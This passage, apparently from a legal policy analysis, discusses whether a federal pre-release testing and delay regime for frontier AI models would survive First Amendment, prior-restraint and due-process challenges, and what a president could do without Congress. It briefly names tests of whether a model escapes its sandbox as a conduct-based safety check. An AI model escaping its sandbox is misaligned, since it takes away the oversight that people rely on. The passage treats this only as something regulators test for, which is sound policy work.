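Model weights are harder to defend as speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly serve as instructions for a machine. Mark and Scher agree, pointing out that nobody discusses a model's individual parameters. The best reply is that a language model's function is to produce language, so its functional and expressive parts cannot be separated.

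First Amendment protection for outputs is more disputed. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that they should be protected because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because developers make expressive choices when they select training data and decide how a model should behave. Barthold compares these choices to editorial control, which the Supreme Court protected in a 2024 case about social media platforms.

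Salib replies that speech needs a protected speaker, and an AI model is not one. In his view, the First Amendment still applies, but less strictly, as it does when the government regulates loudspeakers. Mark and Scher take a position in between and think courts will probably protect outputs as the user's speech, but not as the model's own.

The Supreme Court has not decided any of these questions. Barthold's argument would be powerful against a rule on what chatbots may tell voters, but it is much less persuasive against a test of whether an AI agent breaks into other companies' servers.

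### Is a release permit a prior restraint?

A prior restraint stops speech before it takes place, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard from that case, the government must show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. A federal judge did block a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter on the subject.

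If courts applied that standard to the delay clause, the government would usually lose, because a failed test rarely proves that a release will cause a disaster. Mark and Scher expect a more lenient standard. They compare a release permit to other licensing systems, which can be constitutional if they have four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing a permit
- a prompt decision
- access to a court
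- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Some of these rules come from a 1965 case about a Maryland board that had to approve films before theaters could show them.

How a court reviews the order would also depend on the kind of test. If Commerce failed a model for explaining how to make a nerve agent, a court might see this as regulating the content of speech. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrowly written rule. Mark and Scher think it could meet that standard, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups even in peaceful skills, without requiring proof that an attack was near. A test of whether a model escapes its sandbox concerns conduct, so it should be easier to defend. The order should therefore treat the two kinds of tests separately.

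Opponents worry about how officials would use the power. The Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* warns that any administration could punish a company it considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation. The concern is realistic, since Trump has already told agencies to judge the ideological neutrality of models they buy. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

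A better delay clause might read as follows:

> Commerce shall publish its safety thresholds and shall not consider a model's political or religious views. It shall decide within 30 days of receiving a model. If Commerce misses this deadline, the developer may release the model. Any delay ends after 14 days unless a federal court has upheld it. In court, Commerce must prove that the release would create a serious danger.

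This version would be much easier to defend, but an executive order cannot create a new kind of lawsuit or make judges decide a case quickly. Relying on export law makes this problem worse, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary court review. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but only a statute could reliably provide the prompt review that the clause needs.

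Due process raises a smaller problem. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* argues that the government must define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model. The order could state, for example, that a developer may release a model once it passes the required tests. After that, Commerce would have to give the developer notice and a hearing before withdrawing that permission.

Even the reporting clause could face a free-speech challenge, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) say state disclosure laws may face this problem and describe California as an early test case. Confidential reports of test results should be easier to defend than a requirement to publish opinions about a model's risks.

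### What a president could get without Congress

If section 705 remains in force, a president could probably compel every covered developer to report its training plans, security measures, incidents and existing test results. Commerce could also ask for any audit reports the developer already has. Separately, the president could direct NIST to write a testing standard, and Commerce could require a license to send the weights of dangerous models abroad.

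Purchasing conditions could produce many of the tests and audits, but only from developers willing to accept them.

The government could get short delays and early access through pressure, as it did with GPT-5.6. The Cato Institute says such pressure could be "jawboning", or using threats to get an agreement that officials might not be able to impose by law. Pressure is faster than rulemaking, but it depends on whether current officials are willing to carry out their threats. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows that a court may intervene if officials punish a company for criticizing them.

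Congress would have to provide the rest:

- compulsory tests for developers that have no federal contracts
- a power to delay releases to American users
- a right for victims to sue under federal law
- penalties large enough to deter a frontier developer

Congress would also have to override state AI laws, since an executive order cannot. In July 2026 the FTC sought comment on a policy statement claiming that laws like Colorado's can be preempted if they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

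### Staff, money and secret standards

CAISI would have to run many more tests than it does now. If six developers each finished six major versions a year, and CAISI tested each version for 30 days, it would conduct 36 reviews a year, about three at a time. With 12 people on each review, CAISI would need about 36 full-time testers, plus managers and security staff. The number of testers would double if each developer also had six versions a year that it used only internally.

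Good testers can earn far more at an AI company than in government. Two DPA provisions address staffing, but neither provides funding. LawAI points to one that lets agencies hire people outside the normal civil service process and pay them more. The other allows the government to train a reserve of outside executives for emergencies, but that program has no active units and has largely failed since the Cold War.

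A classified threshold, like the one under Trump's June order, is tolerable in a voluntary review but would create legal as well as practical problems in a mandatory one. It would conflict with the First Amendment requirement of clear standards, and a developer could hardly show that a decision was arbitrary without knowing the reasons for it.

Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* reports that an ethics watchdog sued over this secrecy in September 2026, seeking records of what it called a "secret de facto regulatory regime" for frontier models.

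Commerce could publish the dangers it tests for, the passing score and some sample tasks, while keeping the actual tasks secret, as medical boards do with their exams. If a developer challenged a failing result, a judge could examine the classified tasks in private and hear arguments about them from lawyers with security clearances. This would take longer than an ordinary case, and a 60-day delay might end before the judge ruled.
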